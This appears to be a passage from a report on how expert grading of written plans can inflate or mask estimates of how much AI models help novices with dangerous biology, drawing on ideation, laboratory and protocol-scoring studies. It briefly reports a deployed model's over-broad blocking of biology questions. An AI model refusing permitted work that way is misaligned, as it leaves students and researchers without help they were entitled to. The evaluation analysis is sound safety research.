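The closest direct test used proposals for research on prompting language models. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers to write one proposal each, which took them 5.5 hours on average. A system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas for each of the same topics, removed duplicates, ranked the rest and wrote proposals. In 298 reviews, 79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the system had written each one.

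To make the proposals read alike, the team used the same template for all of them and had a model rewrite them in one style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones.

Reviewers rated the AI proposals as significantly more novel. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10).

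Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had other researchers carry out some of these proposals. They assigned the proposals at random within each person's preferred topics, without revealing the source. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, also unaware of the source, scored the papers and the code.

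| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 behind, so the paper scores exaggerated their advantage by 1.83 points. The final deficit wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead but weak evidence that they were worse.

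#### What could explain the drop

Careless execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and identically for code quality. However, people spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas.

Differences in polish are also unlikely to explain much of why experts overrated the AI proposals, because a model had rewritten both sets in a matching style. Cleaning up the style of attack plans in uplift studies therefore might not remove the bias. The AI proposals may have benefited from being longer and more ambitious. Six of them included plans for people to judge the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer had called the planned work with native speakers a potentially major contribution.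 Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions, however.

Reviewers' comments suggest another cause. Before an idea was carried out, reviewers often judged what it would be worth if it worked. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measures. Likewise, when graders in Amazon's trial rated one phase of a plan, they assumed the earlier phases had worked.

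Some of the drop may be due to chance. In the full 2024 study, AI ideas led human ones on expected effectiveness by only about 0.4 points, but among the ideas that people carried out, the lead was 1.17. Scores that are high partly by chance tend to fall when new reviewers judge the same work. If the extra 0.8 points were entirely due to chance, they would explain only about two fifths of the 1.83-point difference between the drops.

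Repairs could have had the opposite effect. Participants could change the details of an experiment, though not the core method, so the experts may have rescued some flawed ideas. One AI proposal called for nonexistent data on ethical dilemmas, and the researcher who carried it out dropped that part. A beginner following an attack plan might not be able to make such repairs, and a similar error could then make the plan fail.

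#### Did the scores at least rank the ideas?

The reviewers also failed to rank the ideas within each group correctly, which graders can do even when they are too generous to one group. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas, it was −0.32, meaning that proposals rated more exciting tended to lead to papers rated less exciting.

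With so few ideas, these figures are imprecise. For the AI ideas' effectiveness, the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one (about −0.25 to 0.54). Reviewers also disagreed too much for their scores to predict anything well. When Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups, one group's ranking of the best and worst ideas matched the other's 56% of the time, against 50% by chance.

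The experiment also differs from an uplift study. It compared people working alone with a model working alone, so nobody wrote a proposal with a model's help. The ideas all concerned prompting, and the model dates from 2024. The outcome was partly another round of expert opinion, which is a less clear-cut measure than whether a procedure works.

### What happened in the laboratory

Biology has cleaner outcome data. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks with harmless materials. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025, without the filters that block dangerous questions. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

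Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The AI arm did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI access lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

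People with the models tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong reagents or DNA sequences. In a plan-writing study, a quickly produced, detailed list of materials could have earned points for completeness even if the materials were wrong.

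Nobody graded written plans in this trial, but experts did predict its outcome. In a companion survey, specialists and practised forecasters expected 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Given the number of participants, the control arm's true rate could still be 12%, but the plausible range for the AI arm stops at about 13%, so the forecasters greatly overestimated how well people would do with AI models. They had no plans to read, so fluent writing can't have misled them. They may have expected too much of the technology, and graders who guess that a plan had AI help could make the same mistake.

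Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models came to think them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Smaller trials can't settle much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues. Three of five people with a model completed the bacterial exercise at the first attempt, compared with one of five without. If the model made no difference, chance would give the AI arm at least three of those four successes about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Gupta and colleagues list an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift.

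### Why a gap between paper and bench doesn't convict the graders

Effects have been much larger in computer-based ("in silico") tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts working without them on three of the four sets that had expert results.

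Most of the uplift of 4.16 did not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan, because five of the eight problem sets were multiple choice and an answer key decided which responses were right. Graders who fell for good prose therefore don't fully explain the difference between 4.16 and the laboratory estimate of 1.4.

The two trials used many of the same models, so the models are unlikely to explain the difference either. The tasks are a better explanation. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, describes one as testing knowledge and reasoning, and the other as also testing dexterity and familiarity with equipment. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater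 for digital analysis than for physical work.

Practical skill can hide a real improvement in plans. For a task that needs a sound plan,

chance of success = chance that the plan is sound × chance of carrying out a sound plan

Suppose a model triples the share of sound plans from 20% to 60%, but novices can carry out a sound plan only 10% of the time. The success rate then rises from 2% to 6%. In a laboratory trial with 77 people in each arm, about 1.5 people would succeed without the model and 4.6 with it. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the trial would probably find no significant effect, even if graders made no mistakes and reported a threefold uplift in sound plans.

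Comparisons with the attack-plan trials are harder still. Many of their participants were biologists with doctorates, and the most recent trials used far stronger models than anyone had in mid-2025. In those trials, participants also couldn't try a step, see it fail and change the plan.

That kind of feedback can make an error less serious than it looks in a written plan. While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, the team found that an earlier version of the AI system often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A grader who didn't know the machine could easily miss this error, but someone at the machine would notice it at once and could look for the right control.

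### Testing written protocols at the bench

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared rubric scores with laboratory results more directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for novices who used leading models as for novices who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

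Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many feasible protocols. If 10% of the control arm's protocols were feasible, about 34% of the AI arm's would be, and if 40% were, the AI arm's share would be about 76%, not quite double.

AISI scores model-written protocols for feasibility on a 10-point scale. A score below 5 means that an essential component is missing. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) explains the method with a harmless example, making a petunia resistant to a pesticide. To reach any level, a protocol must meet every requirement of the levels below, and the grader stops at the first requirement the protocol fails. A missing essential component therefore caps the score, however good the rest of the protocol is. A separate score gives partial credit.

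AISI then had laboratory staff try selected protocols, and reports that they proved feasible. This is the best published sign that scores from a careful rubric can correspond to real results, but the evidence is limited because models, not the novices, wrote these protocols, and AISI chose which ones to test. Even if ten out of ten had worked, the true failure rate among high-scoring protocols could be as high as a quarter. Tests of only the protocols that pass also can't be used to measure the recognition rate, since some of the rejected ones might have worked too.

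The scores also came from a language model acting as judge. In the petunia task, human experts checked a sample of the answers that the judge had called feasible and downgraded more than 70% of them, often because the protocol relied on a generic carrier for the new gene where the rubric required a specific one by name. The experts were applying the rubric strictly, and Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether naming the carrier makes success more likely. Finding out would require running protocols with and without the name and comparing the results.

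Pencharz and colleagues consider it unclear whether scores for written instructions predict how much a model helps in a laboratory. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That link wouldn't prove that the model helped, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells.

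### The experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies had experts grade plans from both arms of an uplift study and then tested the same plans. An experiment could do so with a harmless task whose result an instrument can measure:

1. Researchers randomly give half the participants a model, and everyone writes a protocol for the same task.
2. Experts who don't know the arm estimate each protocol's chance of success.
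3. Trained technicians, who don't know the arm or the score, run every protocol as written, including those the experts rejected. Alongside each batch they run a protocol already known to work, so that nobody blames a recipe for a bad packet of yeast.
4. Researchers match AI-assisted and control protocols with similar scores, and compare how often they work.

If the graders treat both arms alike, protocols with the same score should succeed about equally often in each arm. Suppose that, among protocols the graders gave a 50% chance of working, half of the control protocols work but only 30% of the AI-assisted ones do. The graders have overrated the AI arm. The researchers would need about 90 matched protocols from each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

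The researchers could also test whether fluency is to blame by having different experts grade a polished and a clumsy version of each protocol. Technicians would need to run each protocol only once, because both versions would contain the same instructions.

The technicians would have to follow the text literally at first, without correcting mistakes. They could then repeat the failed attempts with sensible repairs allowed, which would separate the flaws that stop only beginners from those that also stop experienced people.

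Such an experiment would be expensive, but machines could do some of the work. In three laboratory tests described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a robot ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. *From Protocol to Pipette* proposes a related trial, in which trained staff or an automated laboratory would carry out protocols that novices had designed with AI. With expert scores and a control arm added, the trial would also test the graders.

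Even then, the results would apply mainly to the technical parts of a plan. Attack plans also cover obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and a harmless laboratory task can't test how well operational experts judge those parts.

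## When missed errors inflate uplift and when they mask it

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but arithmetic can show how missed errors would distort a trial's result. It starts from the pass rate, the share of an arm's plans that graders accept as workable. Some of those plans really are workable, and others have fatal flaws that the graders missed. If a share q of the plans is workable, r is the recognition rate and m is the miss rate, the pass rate a is

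a = q·r + (1 − q)·m

Rearranging gives

a = m + q·(r − m)

An arm with no workable plans therefore has a pass rate of m, and each extra percentage point of workable plans raises the pass rate by only r − m points. With a recognition rate (r) of 90% and a miss rate (m) of 40%, the increase is half a point.

### Equal misses hide uplift

Suppose 10% of the control arm's plans are workable and 30% of the AI arm's. Graders treat the arms alike, with the same 90% and 40% rates. Out of 100 plans from each arm, they pass:

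| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Workable plans passed | 9 of 10 | 27 of 30 |
| Flawed plans passed | 36 of 90 | 28 of 70 |
| All plans passed | 45 | 55 |

The model tripled the share of workable plans, but the measured ratio is only 1.2, and the measured difference is 10 percentage points instead of the true 20. Graders missed flaws at the same rate in both arms, but the control arm had more flawed plans, so more of its plans passed by mistake.

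A trial would need about 60 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the true difference between 10% and 30%. It would need about 390 per arm to have the same chance of detecting the measured difference between 45% and 55%. A trial of ordinary size would probably show no significant uplift.

This problem is well known in medical statistics. In *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that used a questionnaire score to decide which men had recovered normal erectile function. By that measure, 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group had recovered, a ratio of about 3.5. An earlier study had found that the questionnaire correctly classified 97% of men with normal function but missed the dysfunction in 12% of men who had it. Correcting for both error rates changed the recovery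 figures to 43% and 2%, a ratio of about 19.

The miss rate distorts the ratio. If graders never passed a flawed plan, they would pass 9 control plans and 27 AI plans in the example above, which is still three to one.

Missed errors also shrink the measured uplift much more when success is rare. In a hypothetical trial where 80% of one group and 40% of the other truly succeed, Cappelleri and Chambers calculate that a 5% miss rate lowers the ratio only from 2 to 1.88. If 3% of AI plans and 1% of control plans are workable, the same miss rate produces pass rates of about 8% and 6%, even when graders recognize every workable plan. The measured ratio then falls from 3 to about 1.3. The published trials are much closer to this second case, since few if any of their attack plans would have worked.

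A simulation in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* had a similar result. When the test for infection wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, the vaccine always looked less effective than it was, even when the test caught infections more often in one group than the other.

### Unequal misses can create uplift

Suppose the model doesn't help, and 10% of the plans in each arm are workable. Graders recognize 90% of the workable plans in both arms. They miss the flaws in 20% of the flawed control plans but in 50% of the flawed AI-assisted plans.

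- Control arm: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 27%
- AI arm: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 54%

The pass rate doubles although the model gave no uplift. All 27 of the extra passes per hundred plans are flawed plans.

Fluency bias could cause such a gap between the miss rates, but the gap could also arise without it if the control arm's flawed plans contain more flaws each. If graders catch each flaw 70% of the time, independently, they pass 30% of flawed AI plans with one flaw each and 2.7% of flawed control plans with three each. If 10% of plans in both arms are workable and graders recognize 90% of those, the overall pass rates are 36% for the AI arm and 11% for the control arm, even though the same share of plans would work as written. The flawed AI plans are still closer to working, which matters if the attacker can find somebody to repair them.

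How well a grader detects an error also depends on the kind of error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested three language models as graders of medical answers, comparing their scores for each original answer with their scores for a version containing a planted error. A grader that guessed would prefer the original half the time. GPT-4.1 could barely tell the two versions apart when the error was a wrong dose. The plausible range for how often it preferred the original was 51% to 60% for those errors, compared with 66% to 73% when the error was a wrong treatment.

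Human graders may have different blind spots, but any blind spot can make them miss flaws at different rates in the two arms. Suppose each flawed plan has one flaw, either a wrong quantity or a missing step, and graders miss 60% of wrong quantities and 20% of missing steps. If missing steps make up three quarters of the flaws in the control arm but only one quarter in the AI arm, graders miss 30% of the control arm's flaws and 50% of the AI arm's.

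### How unequal the misses must be

When the model does help, a somewhat higher miss rate in the AI arm isn't enough to inflate uplift, because it first has to make up for the masking. The break-even point is easiest to find if graders recognize every workable plan, so that r = 1. Writing C for the control arm, the measured difference is then

a_AI − a_C = (q_AI − q_C) + [(1 − q_AI)·m_AI − (1 − q_C)·m_C]

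The first bracket is the true uplift. The second is the distortion, which is the share of AI plans that are flawed but pass, minus the same share for the control arm. Measured uplift is too large only if the distortion is positive, which requires

m_AI / m_C > (1 − q_C) / (1 − q_AI)

If 10% of control plans and 30% of AI-arm plans are workable, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. When graders miss the flaws in 40% of flawed control plans, the difference is inflated only if they miss them in more than 51% of flawed AI-arm plans. If graders recognize 90% of workable plans instead of all of them, that threshold rises to 54%, because they also wrongly reject more plans in the AI arm, which has more workable ones.

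Inflating the ratio takes a much bigger gap between the two arms' miss rates. The control arm has 9 flawed plans for every workable one, and the AI arm has 2.33. The measured ratio therefore exceeds the true one only if the AI arm's miss rate is more than 9/2.33, or 3.86, times the control arm's. This threshold is the same at any recognition rate, provided both arms share it.

A single trial can therefore inflate the difference between the arms and understate the ratio. Suppose again that 10% of control plans and 30% of AI-assisted plans are sound, and that graders pass every sound plan. If they also pass 20% of the flawed plans in the control arm and 40% in the AI arm, the pass rates are 28% and 58%. The measured difference is then 30 points instead of 20, and the measured ratio is about 2.1 instead of 3.

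| Workable AI plans (10% of control plans workable) | Miss-rate ratio needed to inflate the difference | Miss-rate ratio needed to inflate the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | above 1.00 | above 1.00 |
| 30% | above 1.29 | above 3.86 |
| 50% | above 1.80 | above 9.00 |
| 70% | above 3.00 | above 21.0 |

If the model gives no uplift, any extra leniency towards the AI arm makes it look as if it does. The more the model really helps, the more lopsided the grading has to be to exaggerate the effect. Sometimes exaggeration is impossible, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. For example, if graders miss the flaws in 40% of flawed control plans, no amount of leniency towards the AI arm could inflate a true uplift ratio of 3.

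### Counting errors instead of passes

Some trials report how many errors graders found in each plan. Suppose control plans contain 10 errors on average and graders find 80% of them, while AI plans contain 8 and graders find 50%. The graders record an average of 8 errors in control plans and 4 in AI plans. The model seems to have halved the errors based on these counts, but it cut them by only a fifth.

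Missing the same share of errors in both arms distorts error counts less than it distorts pass rates. If the true counts were 10 errors without AI and 8 with it, graders who found 60% of them in each arm would record 6 and 4.8. The difference would shrink from 2 errors to 1.2, but the AI arm would still have a fifth fewer.

This lets us estimate how biased graders would have to be to explain a real result. In its virology trial, Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview, against about 11.6 with only the internet. If graders caught 90% of the failures in the internet-only protocols, those protocols actually averaged about 12.9. For the AI-assisted protocols to have averaged just as many, graders must have caught only a third of their failures. That would be a very large gap in detection between protocols on the same subject, marked with the same 18 gates.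 More probably, the AI-assisted protocols did contain fewer critical failures, though perhaps not as few as the graders recorded.

Anthropic's benchmark of fewer than 1.8 failures applies to the AI arm alone. Because no control arm is subtracted, missed errors can only make the model look more dangerous than it is. Graders who caught 60% of the failures would record a true average of 3.0 as 1.8. To make the model look safer than it is, graders would have to mark sound steps as critical failures.

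### Distrust of AI prose, and rules that nobody passes

Graders who mark down text that sounds like AI can also mask uplift. They catch more of the AI arm's flawed plans but reject more of its workable ones. Suppose again that 10% of control plans and 30% of AI plans are workable. In the control arm, graders recognize 90% of workable plans and miss the flaws in 20% of flawed ones. In the AI arm, suspicion lowers those rates to 60% and 10%. The pass rates are then 27% for the control arm and 25% for the AI arm, so the model appears to have made plans slightly worse even though it tripled the share that were workable.

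A strict pass rule can hide progress even when graders make no mistakes. If a plan passes only when it has no fatal flaws, and every plan in both arms has at least one, both pass rates are zero, so their difference is zero and their ratio is undefined. The result would be the same whether the model had cut the average from twelve fatal flaws to eleven or to one, although in the second case a slightly better model might produce plans that work.

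Small trials make zeros harder to read. If none of 12 plans passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 22%.

### Correcting the pass rate

If researchers know r and m, they can work backwards from the pass rate to the share of workable plans. The method comes from disease screening, where a raw count of positive tests is a poor estimate of how many people are ill. Rogan and Gladen set out the adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI evaluation. Solving the pass-rate formula for q gives

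q = (a − m) / (r − m)

In the masking example, r is 0.9 and m is 0.4:

- Control arm: (0.45 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.10
- AI arm: (0.55 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.30

The correction recovers the true threefold uplift, but only because the example supplies exact values of r and m. If the researchers believed m was 0.45, they would estimate 0% for the control arm and 22% for the AI arm, and the ratio would be undefined. If they believed it was 0.35, they would get 18% and 36%, a ratio of 2. The difference between the arms changes much less, from 22 percentage points to 18. A trial that has only a rough estimate of the miss rate should therefore report corrected uplift as a difference.

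To estimate a 40% miss rate to within five points either way, researchers would need verdicts on about 370 plans known to be flawed. With too few known cases, a corrected estimate can be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 5.3% of those tested were positive for HIV on a rapid test. The data on the test's accuracy included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself.

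#### When graders can barely tell good plans from bad

The correction divides by r − m, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J. As m approaches r, the divisor approaches zero, and small errors in the pass rate become large errors in the answer. With 50 plans in an arm and a pass rate of 50%, the usual margin of error is about 14 points either way. Even if the researchers know r and m exactly, the correction widens it:

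| r − m | Margin of error in the corrected share |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | ±14 points |
| 0.7 | ±20 points |
| 0.5 | ±28 points |
| 0.2 | ±69 points |
| 0.1 | ±139 points |

When r = m, graders pass workable and flawed plans at the same rate. The overall pass rate then doesn't depend on the share of plans that are workable, so that share can't be calculated from it.

The method can also return impossible answers. When Cappelleri and Chambers applied a different definition of success to the sildenafil trial, the correction gave 116.5 successes among 112 treated men. Edwards and colleagues treat such results as a useful warning that the assumed rates can't be right for the people in the study. If graders pass workable plans more often than flawed ones, the pass rate must lie between m and r, so a control arm with 27% passing rules out a miss rate much above 27%, apart from chance.

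#### One correction for both arms

Measuring r and m once and using them for both arms saves work, but it can increase the error. In the inflation example, the miss rates were 20% and 50%. Using their average of 35% for both arms gives estimates of about −15% for the control arm and 35% for the AI arm. The true difference was zero, so the correction increases the error from 27 points to 49.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case among language models that grade other models' answers. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one grader's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared rates put it 33 points behind, and the true difference was well outside the margin of error. The grader's r − m was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on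 Gemma's.

Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left a range from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler advises checking both r − m and how much it differs between the groups, and weakening the conclusion if either looks bad. He also tested an estimator that relies more on the answers people had labelled and less on the grader. It got the direction right but overstated the difference.

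The Rogan–Gladen formula can't raise a count of zero, however poor the checker is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents carrying out transactions and flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The same problem would arise if graders found no fatal flaws in any plan in an arm.

### Which way current trials probably err

Where graders failed every plan, as they did on the strictest measures in Anthropic's trials, no flawed plan passed, so missed errors didn't inflate the pass rates. The strict rule may have masked progress instead.

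Missed errors change point scores more easily, because a single one is enough. The model also applies to points if q is the share of rubric items that a plan truly gets right. Claude Opus 4 and its control arm scored 63% and 25%. If those were the true shares, graders would have to miss the AI arm's errors about twice as often as the control arm's (0.75/0.37) before the measured difference overstated the true one. The experiments on style make some difference in miss rates plausible, but none has measured a twofold difference among specialists reading procedures. So it is not safe to assume that fluency has exaggerated the gap in points.

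Disagreement between graders suggests masking. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated research plans that AI agents had written, some with extra instructions for the task and some without. The average gap between two experts' ratings of the same plan was larger than the gap between the average ratings of the two kinds of plan. The standard measure of agreement was negative, meaning that ratings of the same plan were no more alike than ratings of different plans. If graders in an uplift study were that inconsistent, r and m would be close and the pass rates would hide most of the true uplift. However, the plans may have been similar in quality, as the paper acknowledges.

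Automatic scoring has the same two kinds of error. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that its grader for a DNA-design test could reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

The balance is likely to shift toward inflation when AI-assisted plans have only one or two flaws left. Suppose 5% of them are workable and the other 95% have a single fatal flaw. If graders recognize 90% of the workable plans and catch 70% of the fatal flaws, they would pass about 33 plans in every hundred, and 28 or 29 of those would be flawed. Control plans with several flaws each would hardly ever pass. When a trial first reports a good number of clean plans, most of those plans could therefore contain a fatal flaw that graders missed. Inflation thus looks like the greater risk just when a developer has most reason to act on the result.

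### What each mistake costs

Inflated uplift estimates lead to unnecessary precautions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that users of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, were sent to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Such restrictions hinder students and researchers whether or not the danger is real. Repeated false alarms may also make people slower to respond to a real one.

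Masked uplift can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough protection. A developer might apply Anthropic's limit for Claude Opus 4, a ratio of 2.8, to pass rates. It would then stop a model with a true ratio of 3, but it would clear the same model if graders had missed errors equally in both groups and the measured ratio had fallen to 1.2. The developer could add safeguards later only if it ran the model on its own servers.

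A simple rule combines the two costs. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model unprotected, and C the cost of protecting a harmless one. Precautions are worthwhile if p·L exceeds (1 − p)·C, or

p > C / (C + L)

If the loss would be 20 times the cost of acting, the developer should act whenever the probability of that loss exceeds about 5%. An error that hides uplift is then much more harmful than one that exaggerates it, though the rule requires numerical estimates of both the loss and the cost.

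Anthropic has followed similar reasoning for known weapons. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it called its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 precautionary. By June 2026, Anthropic was assuming by default that Mythos 5 could give significant help with known weapons, unless compelling evidence showed otherwise. Under that policy, inflated scores change little, and masked uplift does harm only if the results look like compelling evidence that the model can't give such help.

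The company concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold for novel weapons but had not crossed it, partly because experts had found flaws in the plans. Missed errors can't explain that conclusion, because missing a flaw only makes a plan look better. Graders who were too strict or who distrusted the model's prose could have produced it.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections for novel weapons anyway and proposes warning levels below the main threshold. With several levels, a modest grading error might move a model up or down one level instead of determining whether it gets any protection.

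Larger errors would still matter. Suppose a developer sees pass rates of 27% in the control arm and 54% in the AI arm, and knows that its graders recognize 90% of workable plans and miss the flaws in 20% of flawed control plans. If they also miss the flaws in 20% of flawed AI-assisted plans, the model has raised the share of workable plans from 10% to 49%, nearly a fivefold uplift. If they miss 50%, the share is still 10% and the model has given no uplift. The developer can't tell which is true without measuring how often its graders miss the flaws in AI-assisted plans.

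## Grading protocols that make experts look for errors

Training medical reviewers helped them find only about one more of nine planted errors. Changing what graders have to do may help more. An error-hunting protocol makes graders search for and check errors before they give a score. Amazon's graders did not have to write down which steps of a plan were wrong. A written list lets researchers see what a grader noticed and delays the overall verdict until the grader has examined the plan's parts.

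### Six checks on a plan for growing tomatoes

Suppose a beginner wants a dozen tomato plants to bear ripe fruit by the end of summer, and owns a one-litre bottle of liquid feed. The plan reads:

1. Sow the seeds 1 cm deep in March and keep the tray at about 20°C.
2. When the seedlings have their first true leaves, move each one into its own pot.
3. Plant them outside, 50 cm apart, after the last frost.
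4. When flowers appear, start feeding once a week. The label says 5 ml of feed per litre of water, so stir 500 ml into a full 10-litre can.
5. Pick the tomatoes when they are red all over.

Step 4 contains a planted error. The can needs 50 ml of feed, and ten times the recommended strength can scorch the roots and kill the plants. A grader who scored each step on a first reading could easily give the plan full marks. An error-hunting protocol would take the grader through six stages:

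1. List the claims that somebody could check. The grader splits the plan into single statements and notes which later steps depend on them. Step 4 contains at least three: the dose on the label, the size of the can and the amount of feed to add. Listing mostly exposes gaps, such as a quantity that the plan never gives.
2. Look up materials and sources. This catches invented products and citations and, if the grader reads the source, misreported findings. Here the label does say 5 ml per litre.
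3. Recalculate the quantities. This catches mistakes of arithmetic, scale and units. Five millilitres for each of 10 litres makes 50 ml, so the grader finds the planted error.
4. Walk through the steps, keeping track of what the person has left. This catches impossible, missing or misordered steps, and limits that the plan has forgotten. It also offers a second chance to catch the wrong dose, because the bottle would be empty after two feeds. The grader then asks whether the plan would reach its goal if everything went right, which catches a sound procedure in an unsound design.
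5. Check the gates. One gate might ask whether the plants are still alive when the fruit forms. A gate for a result can catch errors that are fatal only in combination.
6. Score the plan, with the list of errors in view. The grader also marks any claim that nobody could check.

The last instruction matters more for attack plans than for tomatoes, because some of the relevant facts are secret or have never been tested. Without it, a claim the grader couldn't check looks the same on the score sheet as one the grader confirmed.

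### What changed when translators marked errors

Machine translation offers the best evidence on methods of this kind, and it has a similar problem, since a translation can read beautifully and say the wrong thing. Raters for the field's main annual competition, run by the Conference on Machine Translation, used to give each passage an overall score from 0 to 100. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in leading entries from 2020 instead. Most major errors cost 5 points and most minor ones cost 1. The rankings changed a good deal:

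| Translation | Rank by overall score | Rank by marked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10th of 10 | 3rd of 10 |
| eTranslation system, English to German | 9th of 10 | 6th of 10 |
| Human translation, Chinese to English | 9th of 9 | 2nd of 10 |
| DiDi system, Chinese to English | 2nd of 9 | 9th of 10 |

The human paraphrase was deliberately written to depart as far as possible from the usual wording. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to rate, and that having to point to an actual error stops raters from penalizing a translation for being unusual. Looking for errors may therefore help graders recognize good work as well as catch bad work.

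But much of the change came from using different raters. The original scores came from crowd workers for Chinese and from a mixture of researchers and translators for German. When Freitag and colleagues asked other professional translators for simple overall scores, the rankings largely matched those from marked errors. The two methods agreed much less on single passages, with a correlation of about 0.5, though some of that disagreement is probably noise. Overall scores from good experts might be enough for an uplift study that needs only the average for each arm. Marked errors are more useful for judging whether a particular plan would work.

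Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested the order that the tomato protocol uses, with raters marking errors before scoring. The resulting rankings of 13 English-to-German translation sources agreed with an independent, high-quality set of error marks on 94.9% of the pairs of sources, and plain overall scores did worse. The raters' final scores also matched the independent marks better than scores calculated from their own error counts did. This supports having an expert decide the final score instead of calculating it from error counts.

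Adding up errors has the same drawback as adding up points, since a fatal flaw may count for no more than a few clumsy instructions. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that repeating a flawed passage doubles its penalty, although the quality hasn't changed. Plan graders can still mark errors without adding them up.

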